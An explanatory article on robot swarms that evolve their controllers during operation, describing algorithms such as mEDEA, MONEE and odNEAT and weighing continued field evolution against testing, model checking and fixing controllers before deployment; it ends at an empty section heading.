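# Robot swarms that evolve their controllers during operation, and how they can be tested and verified

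## How a robot swarm can evolve its controllers while it works

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, with no central controller. In embodied evolution, the robots change their own control programs during operation. Each robot runs a program, scores how well it is doing, exchanges copies of programs with robots it meets, and from time to time replaces its program with a new one made by combining and altering those copies. Researchers have worked on the method since about 2000, in simulation and on laboratory robots. It suits places that designers cannot describe well in advance. It also makes the swarm harder to verify, because the programs running a few hours after testing are not the ones that passed the tests. Opinions range from letting the swarm evolve freely to fixing its programs after testing.

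### Swarms, controllers and emergent behaviour

Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, distinguishes a swarm from other groups of robots by three features. It has no single point of control, inside or outside, no job depends on one particular robot, and each robot senses and communicates only over a short distance. So a swarm can lose robots and carry on, and an operator can add more without redesigning it. Kuckling also requires the robots to be relatively simple for the task they do. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, allow robots of any sophistication, provided each one can sense and act only in its immediate surroundings. When Kuckling wrote, he knew of no real-world use of a robot swarm, and he cited a projection that the first would come within ten to fifteen years.

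The standard example is collecting objects, or foraging. Each robot runs a controller, the program or neural network that turns its sensor readings into actions. In *Social learning in swarm robotics*, Bredeche and Fontbonne (2022) simulated this task with at least 100 wheeled robots. Each robot's sensors measured the distance to whatever was nearby and identified it as a wall, a robot or an object. A small neural network converted those readings into speeds for the left and right wheels. Changing the network's 98 adjustable numbers, called parameters, changes how the robot drives.

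A swarm's emergent behaviour is what the robots do as a group as a result of their interactions. Suppose every robot's controller makes it drive toward the nearest object. With five robots this probably works. With fifty, the robots crowd around the same few objects and block each other, and the swarm would collect more if some of them stood aside, an overcrowding effect that Bredeche and Fontbonne describe. Effects like this make swarms hard to design, because the requirement applies to the whole swarm, but a programmer can only write code for individual robots and has to predict the combined result of their interactions.

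### Designing before deployment and during it

Engineers usually design a swarm's controller offline, meaning before deployment, and it doesn't change afterward. They can write it by hand and revise it until the swarm behaves as intended, or have a computer search for it. Many researchers use an evolutionary algorithm for the search. The algorithm starts with a batch of candidate controllers, often random ones, each defined by a genome, which is a list of parameters or the text of a program. A simulator runs every candidate and scores how well it did the task, using a formula called an objective function. The algorithm discards the poor candidates, makes altered copies of the good ones, and repeats. At the end, the engineers load the best controller onto every robot.

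Wheels slip and sensors misread in ways that a simulator does not reproduce, so a controller that did well in simulation often does worse on real robots. This loss of performance is called the reality gap. Kuckling reports that Hasselmann and colleagues compared methods for evolving neural networks in simulation, using twenty small robots and five missions. Without special countermeasures, the sophisticated evolutionary methods did about as badly in reality as a very simple network. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a project that narrowed the gap by first measuring how its real robots interact, then building those measurements into the simulator and improving the hardware. Even so, the robots could bump into each other while forming a circle and end in a pile-up. They acted only on local observations, but a central server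 could stop the whole swarm or load new controllers by radio, and a swarm in the field may not have such a server.

Online design searches for controllers after deployment, so the controllers change while the robots do their job. Online methods differ in where the computing happens. *Achieving Connectivity Between Wide Areas Through Self-Organising Robot Swarms Using Embodied Evolution*, by Hansen, Nichele and colleagues, distinguishes off-board from on-board evolution. In off-board evolution, the robots send their scores to an external computer, which produces new controllers and sends them back. In on-board evolution, the robots do all of this on their own processors.

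These methods also differ in whether the robots exchange genomes. In encapsulated evolution, each robot learns alone, keeping a private collection of genomes and trying them one at a time. In distributed evolution, each robot carries a single genome and swaps copies with the robots it meets. Swapping lets a good solution spread, but controllers improve very little if the area is large and the robots rarely meet. Hybrid schemes combine a private collection with exchange.

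Real systems can move between these categories. In the drone system of *On Learning-Based Traffic Monitoring With a Swarm of Drones* (2025), every drone starts with parameters from earlier training. A coordinator then pools the experience of all the drones, updates the parameters and gives each drone the same new copy, so somebody could at least look up which parameters the drones are running. If the coordinator fails, each drone goes on learning from its own data alone, with reduced performance, and the drones' parameters diverge.

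### What counts as embodied evolution

*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes a setting much like the yard, in which many robots collect objects that stand for food or energy and exchange genetic material as they go. Robots that collect more are more likely to pass on their programs, and no human has to evaluate, breed or reposition anything. Watson, Ficici and Pollack built a first version with eight robots.

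The definition in general use is later. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, require two or more robots and three features:

- Decentralised: no central authority picks which genomes reproduce or which ones go. The robots assess, exchange and select, using information available locally.
- Online: controllers change while the robots go about their work, in the place where they work, and the process continues after deployment.
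- Parallel: the robots act and evolve at the same time in the same environment, and meet often enough to exchange genomes.

The drone system does not meet the decentralised condition while its coordinator is running. A robot learning alone does not meet it either, because it exchanges nothing with other robots.

In embodied evolution, only the robots' controllers evolve, though the word "embodied" leads some readers to think that their bodies do too. The controllers are digital objects on physical machines. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, suggest calling this "weakly embodied" and keeping "strongly embodied" for systems that make new physical things. Recent work also uses other names for the same family of methods, mainly "social learning" and "decentralised learning and execution".

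### The loop that each robot runs

Bredeche and colleagues give a generic control loop for embodied evolution. Every robot runs its own instance, and the instances are not synchronised. Each robot usually starts with a random controller, though an engineer can instead load one developed offline.

The robot then senses and acts. This is its ordinary work, and evolution does not interrupt it.

Each robot scores its own controller while it works. If there is a task, the robot tracks something it can measure on board, such as objects collected or collisions. These scores are noisy because a new controller takes over wherever the robot happens to be, so a mediocre controller that starts among the objects may outscore a good one that starts in an empty corner. One remedy is to run promising controllers again and prefer those with a high score and little variation. The score is also individual,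 so it may not match what the robot contributes to the swarm. In the overcrowding example, a robot that stands aside helps the others but scores zero.

The robots then mate, meaning they exchange genomes, usually when they come within communication range. Each robot sends its own genome, often with its score attached, and receives the other's. In some versions, the robots instead broadcast their genomes continuously over a short range. Each robot stores the genomes it receives.

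The robot replaces its controller when a condition is met, such as the controller's allotted time or the robot's virtual energy running out. Virtual energy is a counter that falls as the robot acts and rises when it does something useful. The robot selects one or more parents from the stored genomes by score, at random, or by another criterion such as genetic similarity. It then makes a new genome by variation, which means combining the parents (crossover), changing some of the numbers slightly (mutation), or both. Finally, it discards its old genome, activates the new one and keeps working.

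Some versions merge steps. In Bredeche and Fontbonne's simulation of one simple task, a robot sends part of its parameters and its score at each encounter, and the receiver compares that score with its own before deciding whether to copy the parameters. The score is the number of objects the robot captured in the last 400 time steps. At first the robots moved more or less at random and collected almost nothing, but in all 32 independent runs collection rose gradually to a plateau. In the run they examined closely, the whole swarm ended up with one shared value for each parameter. The final behaviours were similar from run to run, but the parameter values behind them could differ. Bredeche and Fontbonne had switched mutation off to study copying by itself. With mutation on, new values keep appearing.

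### One robot through one generation

This example of the loop uses invented numbers and a controller much smaller than a real one. Each robot has a left and a right sensor, which read 1 when an object is on their side and 0 otherwise. The controller adds to a fixed forward speed on each wheel. The genome is four numbers. The first two set how much an object on the left speeds up the left and right wheels, and the last two do the same for an object on the right. A robot steers left when its right wheel turns faster, and right when its left wheel does. Each controller runs for ten minutes, and its score is the number of objects collected per minute so far.

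Robot 7 starts with the genome (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6). When an object is on its left, its right wheel turns slightly faster than its left wheel, so it drifts toward the object. When an object is on its right, the right wheel turns much faster, so it turns away and misses nearly everything on that side. In ten minutes it collects three objects, a score of 0.3, and meets three other robots.

| Robot 7's clock | Meets | That robot's score so far | Genome received |
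|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | Robot 4 | 2 objects in 4 minutes: 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Minute 5 | Robot 15 | 0 objects in 5 minutes: 0 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Minute 7 | Robot 12 | 6 objects in 8 minutes: 0.75 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2) |

Robot 12's genome makes it steer firmly toward objects on either side. Robot 4's genome makes it go straight when an object is on the left and veer a little toward objects on the right. Robot 15's genome makes it turn away from any object.

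At minute 10, robot 7's time is up. It picks the two best-scoring genomes, those of robots 12 and 4, as parents. Crossover takes the first and third numbers from robot 12 and the second and fourth from robot 4, which gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3). Mutation then changes the third number from 0.7 to 0.9, and robot 7 immediately activates (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3). This controller should steer toward objects on either side, more sharply on the right than either parent did. That may be an improvement, or the robot may now swing past its target. No robot in the yard has run this controller before, so the only way to find out is to let robot 7 drive with it.

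Robot 4 had been running its controller for four minutes when it met robot 7 at minute 2, so it replaced that controller at minute 8. Robot 12 replaced its own at minute 9. By the time robot 7 builds on their genomes, it has no information that any robot is still running either one. Robot 7's old genome, which turns away from objects on the right, is still in the memories of the robots that robot 7 met, and one of them could use it as a parent. That is unlikely, at least when selection goes by score, because the genome scored only about 0.3.

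### What a test result belongs to

Verification checks the swarm against a specification, a statement of what the swarm must and must not do. For the yard, the specification might require the swarm to collect at least 100 objects an hour, stay inside the walls and never run into a person. Validation checks that the swarm does what its users need. A swarm can pass verification but fail validation if the specification is wrong. For example, if the owner wanted the heavy objects gone, the swarm could meet the specification by collecting 100 light objects an hour near the gate and leaving the heavy ones behind.

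Testing means running the system in chosen situations and observing what happens. It can serve both purposes, but it covers only those situations. Verification can also use mathematical proof, which covers every situation that a model of the system allows, but the result is only as reliable as the model.

A specification includes more than the score that evolution uses. Robot 7's score counts only the objects it collects, with no penalty for hitting people, so a mutation that made a robot collect faster but also hit people's ankles would spread. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* presents a language for specifying a swarm's mission, and software that translates the specification into an objective function for offline design. People can therefore see how the search's objective relates to the user's request. Because the design happens offline, someone can also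 inspect the resulting controller before any robot is deployed.

A test result applies to the controllers that were running during the test. With offline design, every robot runs the same controller throughout, so the main worry is whether the field resembles the test site. With embodied evolution, the robots replace their controllers as they work, so the result gradually stops applying to the swarm. If each of twenty robots replaces its controller every ten minutes, there are 120 replacements an hour, or one every thirty seconds on average. After ten minutes, no robot is running the controller it started with, unless evolution happened to recreate it. Testing every possible controller beforehand is infeasible. Even if each of the 98 parameters in Bredeche and Fontbonne's network could take only two values, there would be about 3 × 10²⁹ different controllers.

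When ordinary software changes after testing, a developer makes the change, gives it a version number, and can test it before release. In the generic loop, variation produces a new genome and the next step activates it, so the genome's first trial takes place in the field.

No one has a list of which controllers are running. Each robot replaces its controller on its own schedule, using parent controllers it picked up in chance encounters, and nothing outside the robots oversees the process. An operator could have every robot keep a log and read the logs when the robots come back, which would help an investigator explain an accident afterwards but would not help anyone predict what the swarm is about to do.

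Even with a complete list of the twenty current controllers, testing each one by itself could miss faults in the swarm's emergent behaviour, which comes from all twenty at once. The combination also changes every thirty seconds. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), a proposal for robots that modify their own software and hardware, lists collective verification as a need for future swarms because a local change can make the whole swarm unsafe, but it does not set out a method there.

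Kuckling warns that robots in embodied evolution risk damaging themselves or their surroundings unless safety measures are in place beforehand, especially early on, when many of the controllers are bad. Bredeche and colleagues accept that adaptation may go in directions users do not want. They say users cannot be expected to monitor and closely control the learning, and that such supervision may be impossible in the situations where adaptive robots are most useful. Someone who can supervise a swarm minute by minute could often have designed its controllers beforehand.

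Some things stay the same while the controllers change. Robot 7 has the same motors, top speed and evolutionary loop at minute 11 as at minute 9, so earlier tests of these remain valid. Any argument that earlier tests still apply in the field has to rest on what stays the same, or on limits that engineers set before the swarm left.

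## The case for letting a deployed swarm keep evolving

Researchers who want swarms to keep evolving in the field start their case with the environment where the robots will work. Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben (2019), in *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning*, consider a group of robots in an environment that nobody understood well at design time. They argue that engineers can neither develop nor validate adequate controllers for such an environment, so the robots have to adapt once they are there. If that is right, fixing the controllers after testing provides little assurance, because the tests would have taken place in the wrong environment.

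### What supporters expect from it

According to *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, robots with fixed rules are brittle because they cannot adjust when the terrain changes or when a sensor drifts or fails. People also cannot easily repair them in space, underground or in the deep sea. The basic premise of *Individual, Social and Evolutionary Adaptation in Collective Systems*, by Haasdijk, Eiben and Winfield, is that future robots will have to change their control systems without human intervention.

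In their 2018 review, Bredeche and colleagues give further reasons why a designer may be unable to plan ahead. The users may not yet know exactly what they want, or the robots' interactions with each other and with a familiar environment may be too complex to predict. The second reason would extend the argument well beyond the seabed, because robots can crowd around the same few objects even in a precisely measured yard. But unpredictable interactions are also a reason to test the whole swarm together before deployment, and that test is most useful if the controllers don't change afterwards.

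Evolving on the robots also avoids the reality gap. Each genome is scored on the real robots, so a controller that works only in a simulator cannot spread. Bredeche and colleagues point out that the evolutionary algorithm, rather than the controller, must now transfer from simulation, and they think this transfer "may be less problematic". But real robots take too much time and money for most of the detailed analysis, so researchers still do it in simulation, and a lifetime or mutation rate that suits simulated robots could suit real ones badly.

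Ficici, Watson and Pollack, who coined the term "embodied evolution" in 1999, expected evolution to run faster on several robots at once. The yard's swarm replaces 120 controllers an hour, which makes it hard to test but also lets it try 120 new controllers in the time a robot working alone would try six. Each robot also spends less time running bad controllers, which reduces wear. Twenty robots learning separately would run as many trials, but they would repeat each other's mistakes.

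Evolution can also continue after the swarm loses robots, because every robot carries the whole procedure and robots store copies of each other's genomes. If robot 12 gets stuck in a ditch a minute after meeting robot 7, robot 7 still has robot 12's genome. A swarm that lost many robots would probably evolve more slowly, because the remaining robots would meet less often.

The case for letting a deployed swarm keep evolving has so far rested on what the method should make possible. Bredeche and colleagues propose using it for exploration, search and rescue, monitoring, construction and mining, but they acknowledge that the tasks studied so far, such as navigation, surveillance and foraging, are too simple to be of much interest. In *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics*, Janzen, Maselli and colleagues (2025) give embodied evolution as an example of how robots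 can adapt in real time. They add that algorithms for swarm coordination and cooperation have achieved remarkable results in controlled experiments with fewer than ten robots.

### mEDEA: evolution without a task score

Most versions of embodied evolution need someone to write a formula for scoring the robots. *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, presents an algorithm for cases where nobody can write that formula because the designers don't know what the robots will need to survive where they are going. The algorithm is mEDEA, short for "minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation". The researchers assume only that the robots must stay in working order and keep meeting, so that genomes can pass between them.

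Each robot stores one active genome and a list, empty at first, of genomes that arrive from other robots. It then repeats these steps:

1. For a fixed lifetime (400 time steps in the simulations), it drives according to its active genome and continuously broadcasts that genome over a short range. The broadcast contains no score, because no robot calculates one.
2. Meanwhile, it adds any genome it receives to its list.
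3. At the end of the lifetime, it deletes its active genome, picks one genome from the list at random, mutates it slightly and activates the result. Then it empties the list.
4. If the list was empty, the robot stands still, with no controller, until it receives a genome from a passing robot.

In the yard, robot 7 had received genomes from robots 4, 15 and 12 by the end of its ten minutes. Under mEDEA, it would pick one at random, with a one-in-three chance of picking the genome from robot 15, which turns away from every object.

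Some genomes still spread more than others. If a genome reaches six robots during its lifetime, and each of them picks one genome at random from four, it leaves an average of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 descendants. A genome that reaches only two such robots leaves an average of 0.5, and its line will probably die out. Genomes that make robots meet others therefore tend to take over, provided they also keep the robot running long enough to meet them.

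This only works if the robots receive different sets of genomes. In a swarm of N robots where everyone receives everyone else's genome, each list holds N − 1 genomes, and each genome leaves on average (N − 1) × 1/(N − 1) = 1 descendant, however its robot behaves. The swarm's genomes then change at random. The mEDEA paper therefore requires that at least one robot receives fewer than N − 1 genomes. An engineer who gave the yard's robots radios that reached from wall to wall would unintentionally remove the selection.

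The designer also has to decide how much mutation to allow. In mEDEA, the genome includes a number, σ (sigma), that sets the typical size of a mutation and itself evolves. At each transmission, the algorithm multiplies σ by either 0.65 or 1.35, keeping it between 0.01 and 0.5. Going from the upper limit to the lower takes about nine steps, but going back up takes about thirteen, which biases the search toward small changes.

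The other choices are the lifetime, the broadcast range, the sensors, the layout of the neural network and what to do about robots that stop. In simulations where the robots had to collect food to keep moving, the simulator gave new energy to any robot that ran out. In the field, somebody would have to do this, and the paper treats such help as something to minimise. The whole swarm can also go extinct if no robot meets another during one lifetime.

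In EDQD, a variant from *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018), each robot broadcasts an archive of the best genomes it has tried so far instead of the genome it is running. A good genome can therefore keep spreading after the robot has switched to another.

### MONEE: adding a job to do

A swarm running mEDEA does the user's task only by accident. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) set out to make robots perform a task without losing their ability to survive. These goals can conflict, because a robot that concentrates on collecting objects may let its battery run down, or stray out of communication range and never pass on its genome.

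The MONEE algorithm leaves survival to the environment, as in mEDEA, but uses task performance to choose parents. A robot alternates between an active phase and an "egg" phase. While active, it drives around and earns credits for its work, for example one for each object it collects, with a separate count for each type of task. In the egg phase it stands still and receives the genome and current credit counts of any active robot that comes within range. The sender keeps its own credits. When the egg phase ends, the robot ranks the genomes it received by their credits, picks one with a probability that depends on its rank, mutates it and becomes active again.

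If there are several tasks, the robots might all choose the easiest. MONEE deals with this by having each egg calculate an exchange rate, which makes credits for a task worth more when they are scarce among the genomes it received. One simple way to set the rate is to divide the total number of credits by the number for that task. In an invented example, an egg has received 18 credits for green objects and 4 for red ones, so a green credit is worth 22/18 ≈ 1.2 and a red credit 22/4 = 5.5.

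| Genome | Green objects | Red objects | Plain total | Total after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 16.5 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 8.6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 18.9 |

Genome C ranks last by plain total but first after the exchange, so the egg is most likely to pick the genome that does the task the others neglect. The egg needs no information about the rest of the swarm, but its exchange rate reflects only the robots that happened to pass by.

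In simulations with 100 robots, swarms running MONEE collected far more objects than swarms running mEDEA and spread their genomes about as well. MONEE's exchange rate made little difference until the simulator rewarded robots for specialising in one colour. With that reward, most MONEE swarms without the exchange rate collected one colour almost exclusively.

The designer has to decide which actions earn credit, but less obvious settings matter too. When Haasdijk and colleagues shortened the robots' active phase, for example, the number of objects a robot collected had a much stronger effect on whether it left descendants. Robots also lose working time to the egg phase, which lasted 200 steps after an active phase of about 2,000, so roughly one robot in eleven was standing still at any moment.

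### odNEAT: growing the network and replacing it only when it fails

mEDEA and MONEE change the numbers in a neural network but leave its layout alone. Someone has to choose that layout beforehand, usually after a lot of experimenting, and a poor choice limits what the robots can learn. Silva, Urbano and colleagues (2015), in *odNEAT*, let the layout evolve as well. Their robots start with simple networks that connect the sensors directly to the wheels, and mutation occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

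Each robot stores a population of up to 40 genomes, a list of recent failures called the tabu list, and a virtual energy level. A genome's score is its average energy over time, which is less sensitive to a lucky or unlucky start. The robot occasionally broadcasts its active genome and its energy level. A robot that receives a genome rejects it if the genome resembles one on the tabu list. If the robot already has the same genome, it uses the new energy reading to improve its estimate of the score. Otherwise it adds the genome to its population, removing the weakest one if the population is full.

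A new neuron usually needs some tuning before it helps, so a network that has just gained one would tend to lose to older, better-tuned networks. odNEAT protects such networks by grouping similar networks into species and dividing each network's score by the size of its species. For example, if one species has eight networks that each score 64 and another has two that each score 30, the adjusted scores are 8 and 15. The robot then picks the smaller species as the parent species with a probability of 15/(8 + 15), or about 65 per cent, although its networks score less than half as much. The same formula sets how often a robot broadcasts its genome.

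To combine two networks with different layouts, the algorithm has to identify which parts correspond. odNEAT gives each new neuron or connection a precise timestamp when it first appears. Parts with the same timestamp have a common origin, so the algorithm can line them up.

The robot replaces its controller only when the energy runs out. It then puts the failed genome on the tabu list, picks a species and two parents from it, combines and mutates them, and activates the result. The new controller is guaranteed a 50-second trial, because it may have taken over when the robot was in a bad position.

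odNEAT replaces a controller only when it fails. Silva and colleagues based this rule on preliminary simulations that compared odNEAT with two algorithms that replaced controllers at regular intervals. The regular replacements disrupted group behaviour, and the new controllers usually did worse than the old ones. Both algorithms did better when they were changed to wait for failure too.

Waiting could also help with testing. If every robot in the yard kept its energy up, the swarm would stop producing new controllers, and testers could collect and test the current set. That set would stay current only until conditions changed enough for a controller to fail. If the energy formula, like robot 7's score, counted only objects, a robot that collects quickly but hits people's ankles could keep its controller indefinitely.

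The designer writes that formula, and has to write a new one for each task. For driving around without hitting anything, the change in energy at each step depended on

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − d_r) × (1 − d_w)

where V measures the speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and d_r and d_w are the strongest readings from the sensors that detect robots and walls. All of these run from 0 to 1. The product is high only if the robot drives fast, straight and well away from everything. For gathering in one group, the formula instead gave a robot three units of energy for every different genome it had received in the last ten steps, as an estimate of how many robots were near. The designers also had to choose the mutation rates and the length of the trial, and did so by experiment, in a simulator with five robots.

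Semwal, Kulkarni and Nair (2018), in *On an Immuno-inspired Distributed, Embodied Action-Evolution cum Selection Algorithm*, doubt that one controller can cover an ever-growing number of tasks, however well it evolves. Their robots build up a collection of small controllers, each for a certain range of sensor readings. When the readings match nothing in the collection, the robot creates a random controller and starts improving it. Robots within range of each other share their controllers. The designer sets how different two readings must be to count as separate situations. One controller has to handle everything if the setting is too loose, and the robot accumulates many controllers for very specific tasks if it is too strict.

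### Social learning: copying from a robot that does better

Some robots copy controllers without waiting for the end of a lifetime or for a failure. In Watson, Ficici and Pollack's original scheme, a high-scoring robot broadcast parts of its genome often and rarely accepted parts from others, while a low-scoring robot did the opposite. Good genes therefore spread from high-scoring robots to low-scoring ones without any robot comparing two scores.

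Bredeche and Fontbonne's foraging robots do compare scores, and each copies some of the parameters of a robot that scores higher. Suppose robot 7 worked this way and, with a score of 0.3, met robot 12 and received the first two of its four numbers. Robot 7's genome would immediately change from (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6), a combination neither robot had run before. It would now steer firmly toward objects on its left and still turn away from objects on its right. Robot 7 could change again at its next meeting, so its controller might last less than a minute.

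Heinerman and colleagues call this kind of exchange robot-to-robot learning. Animals learn by watching each other, and people can also explain things, but robots can transfer the controller itself. In their experiments, this sped up learning at almost all the parameter settings they tried, reduced the number of badly performing robots and made it more likely that at least one robot became good. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can social learning increase learning speed, performance or both* (Heinerman, Stork and colleagues, 2017), noted that the literature disagreed about the benefits and found that they could vary with the parameter settings even within a single system. So the designer still has to find good settings, as well as choose the score and how much of a controller to send.

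### Decentralised learning and execution

Cazenille and colleagues group embodied evolution and social learning under the name "decentralised learning and execution". They chose the term to be familiar to researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. They contrast this approach with "design then deploy", which covers hand-written controllers, offline evolution and the popular method of centralised training with decentralised execution.

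In centralised training, the learning algorithm can use information from all the robots at once. After deployment, each robot runs its controller using only what it senses and receives locally. The swarm is then decentralised, but its controllers no longer change. Under decentralised learning and execution, the robots also learn in the field, with no human or central computer involved.

Cazenille and colleagues accept that designing controllers before deployment is enough in many cases. They want swarms to keep evolving when the environment is unknown before deployment or changes afterwards. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains why a central computer could not keep up with the changes. Robots in a swarm can pass information only to their immediate neighbours, and it spreads slowly compared with the size of the swarm, so it cannot all be gathered in one place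 while the environment is changing.

Learning in the field is also harder, and some of the usual shortcuts don't work there. One is to put the same controller on every robot and score the swarm as a whole. This reduces the problem to a search for one good set of parameters, but it needs a coordinator to score the swarm and hand out the next set.

Another difficulty is the credit assignment problem, or working out how much each robot contributed to the result. An exact answer requires replaying the same situation with every combination of robots, and the number of combinations doubles with each robot added. Twenty robots have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. That is a lot to run even in a simulator, and a situation in a real yard cannot be replayed at all.

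In most of this work, each robot judges itself by a formula that a person wrote in advance. Cazenille and colleagues warn that the slightest mismatch between the robot's score and the good of the swarm can make the whole swarm settle on worse behaviour. Robots can reduce this mismatch by sharing what they know about the group's performance, but that doesn't solve the problem. The researchers add that centralised training also often estimates each robot's contribution poorly. Their argument shows that centralised training can't be used in some places, but not that robots learning by themselves there will learn the right thing.

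### How much control the proponents want

The review by Bredeche and colleagues has one paragraph on safety and ethics, in its research agenda. They write that deploying this technology responsibly requires people to make sure they can control how the robots adapt. But they also want people to restrict the adaptation as little as possible, so that learning stays effective and open-ended, meaning that the swarm keeps exploring new behaviours and builds more complex ones when it needs them. These two aims are in tension. For example, a rule that keeps the yard's robots two metres from people also rules out any useful behaviour in which a robot works beside a person.

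Bredeche and colleagues doubt that users can supervise the learning, so they consider safeguards built into the robots. They mention proposals for making robots behave ethically, for instance by having them add up the good and bad consequences of an action or generalise from cases where people agree on the right response. For embodied evolution, they suggest that users could guide the process with feedback, which the robots would use to build a model of what users want. The robots could then consult this model when no user is around.

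In the yard, the owner might watch some of the robots at work and give lower scores to any that drove close to people. The model would learn to score robots the same way. It would be less reliable on behaviours unlike any the owner had judged, and evolution keeps producing those. It could also score some robots too highly, and because genomes with high scores would spread, evolution would tend to select for those errors. Bredeche and colleagues say only that the idea "could conceivably" work, and report no experiment that tried it on a swarm.

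If engineers fixed the model before deployment, they could at least test it by running it on video of robots behaving well and badly and checking its output. But if the robots kept updating the model during operation, those tests would go out of date, as tests of the evolving controllers would.

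## The case for testing a swarm and then fixing its controllers

The opposite approach is to design the controllers offline and keep them unchanged after deployment. Engineers can then test and correct the exact software that the robots will run, and sometimes prove properties of it.

### Why finish the design first

Francesca and Birattari (2016), in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, describe the disadvantages of designing a swarm's controllers online, while the robots operate, rather than offline in simulation. A simulator runs faster than real time, and a bad controller in a simulator damages nothing. Working robots have limited computing power and time, so they can't search as widely. Somebody also has to rule out dangerous candidates in advance, which narrows the search further. And each robot has to measure its success from what it can sense locally. In the studies they reviewed,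 online methods had tackled simpler and less varied tasks than offline ones.

They accept that online methods can use information about the real site, but they leave open which approach works better, because researchers had rarely compared design methods under the same conditions.

Offline design has worked on real robots. Their review describes ten robots that returned to base, spread out, gathered and monitored an area on a 330-by-190-metre stretch of water beside the Tagus in Lisbon. The robots' controllers were evolved in simulation and transferred well to the water. A program called Chocolate builds controllers by combining ready-made behaviours, and on five tasks with twenty real robots it did better than the human designers in the study. Another team chose a controller so simple that only 194,481 versions were possible, simulated them all, and ran the best one thirty times on forty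 real robots. Simulating every version would be impossible for the 98-parameter network from the foraging simulations. Many offline studies also test only in simulation, though, and Francesca and Birattari want real robots to become the main way of judging both kinds of method.

*Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the case for designing controllers before the robots start work with an imaginary gardener, Fiorella, who takes her swarm to three or four gardens a day. Each customer fills in a web form with the jobs to do and the size and shape of the garden. While Fiorella drives there, her computers run simulations to design a controller for that garden. She uploads it on arrival and the robots start work. If the robots evolved their controllers on the spot instead, they would drive badly through the flower beds at the start of each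 visit, and the visit might end before they improved.

Fiorella doesn't test the controller on her robots either. Birattari and colleagues exclude such tests because a trial in every garden would put her out of business. She has to rely on how well the design method did in earlier gardens, so they define a class of missions, which is a set of possible jobs and how often each one comes up. If a method had worked in 980 of 1,000 gardens drawn from that class, Fiorella could expect it to work in about 98 per cent of the next ones. They complain that researchers rarely collect this kind of record. In a typical study, researchers try a method on one mission, don't compare it with any other method, and often let a person adjust it until the behaviour looks right.

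Their argument therefore supports fixing the controllers more than testing them. A supporter of embodied evolution could build a similar record for an evolutionary loop, which also stays the same from garden to garden. Offline design has the extra benefit that the controller exists before the robots start, so people with more time than Fiorella has can examine it.

### Checking every possible run

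Model checking automatically covers every situation that a model allows, which testing can't do. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and states a property that the system should have. A program then searches every path through the states. If a path breaks the property, the program prints that path as a counterexample.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this to the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep a swarm together. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a message, and any robot within radio range replies. If the number of replies falls below a threshold, alpha, the robot turns round, because so few replies suggest that it is leaving the swarm. Once it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from bunching up.

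The researchers replaced the real floor with a small grid, starting at five squares by five, whose edges wrap round so that a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot occupies one square, faces one of four directions and can hear robots in the eight surrounding squares. The property they wanted was

□◇con_i

for every robot i, where con_i means "robot i is in contact with at least alpha others", □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some later time". A robot may lose contact, but it must always regain it eventually.

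The number of states grows quickly with the number of robots. On this grid a robot has 25 squares, 4 directions and 2 modes (driving normally or trying to get back), which makes up to 200 states. Two robots have up to 200² = 40,000 combinations, three have 8 million, and twenty have about 10⁴⁶. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) tried to reduce the number by recording positions relative to a reference, so that the program need not treat symmetrical arrangements as different, but the number still multiplies with every robot added.

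When all the robots moved at once, the property held for two robots on every grid that Dixon and colleagues tried. With three robots it failed. The counterexample on the five-by-five grid begins like this, with each position given as (column, row):

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), heading north | (0,1), heading north | (1,0), heading south |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2) | (1,4), out of contact |
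| 3 | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,0), now heading north |
| 4 | (0,3) | (0,4) | (1,1) |

Robots 1 and 2 are still in radio contact, so neither turns. Robot 3 turns round and follows them at the same speed, always two rows behind. Extending the radio range or raising alpha from one to two did not remove the problem. A separate simulation showed the same behaviour, and roboticists already knew of the flaw.

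A verification result depends on the model as well as the algorithm. When Dixon and colleagues modelled the robots as moving one at a time, even two robots could lose each other permanently. The researchers had to judge for themselves which model was closer to how the real robots behaved, and they chose simultaneous movement.

Dixon and colleagues' model describes one robot and then copies it. If the yard's twenty robots each ran a different evolved controller, an engineer would need twenty descriptions and have to repeat the check after every replacement. Some of the three-robot checks took more than an hour on a 2012 desktop computer, and the yard's swarm replaces a controller every thirty seconds. Dixon and colleagues also started from a diagram of a few behaviours that engineers had drawn up, and an evolved neural network with 98 parameters comes with no such diagram.

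### Proofs for any number of robots

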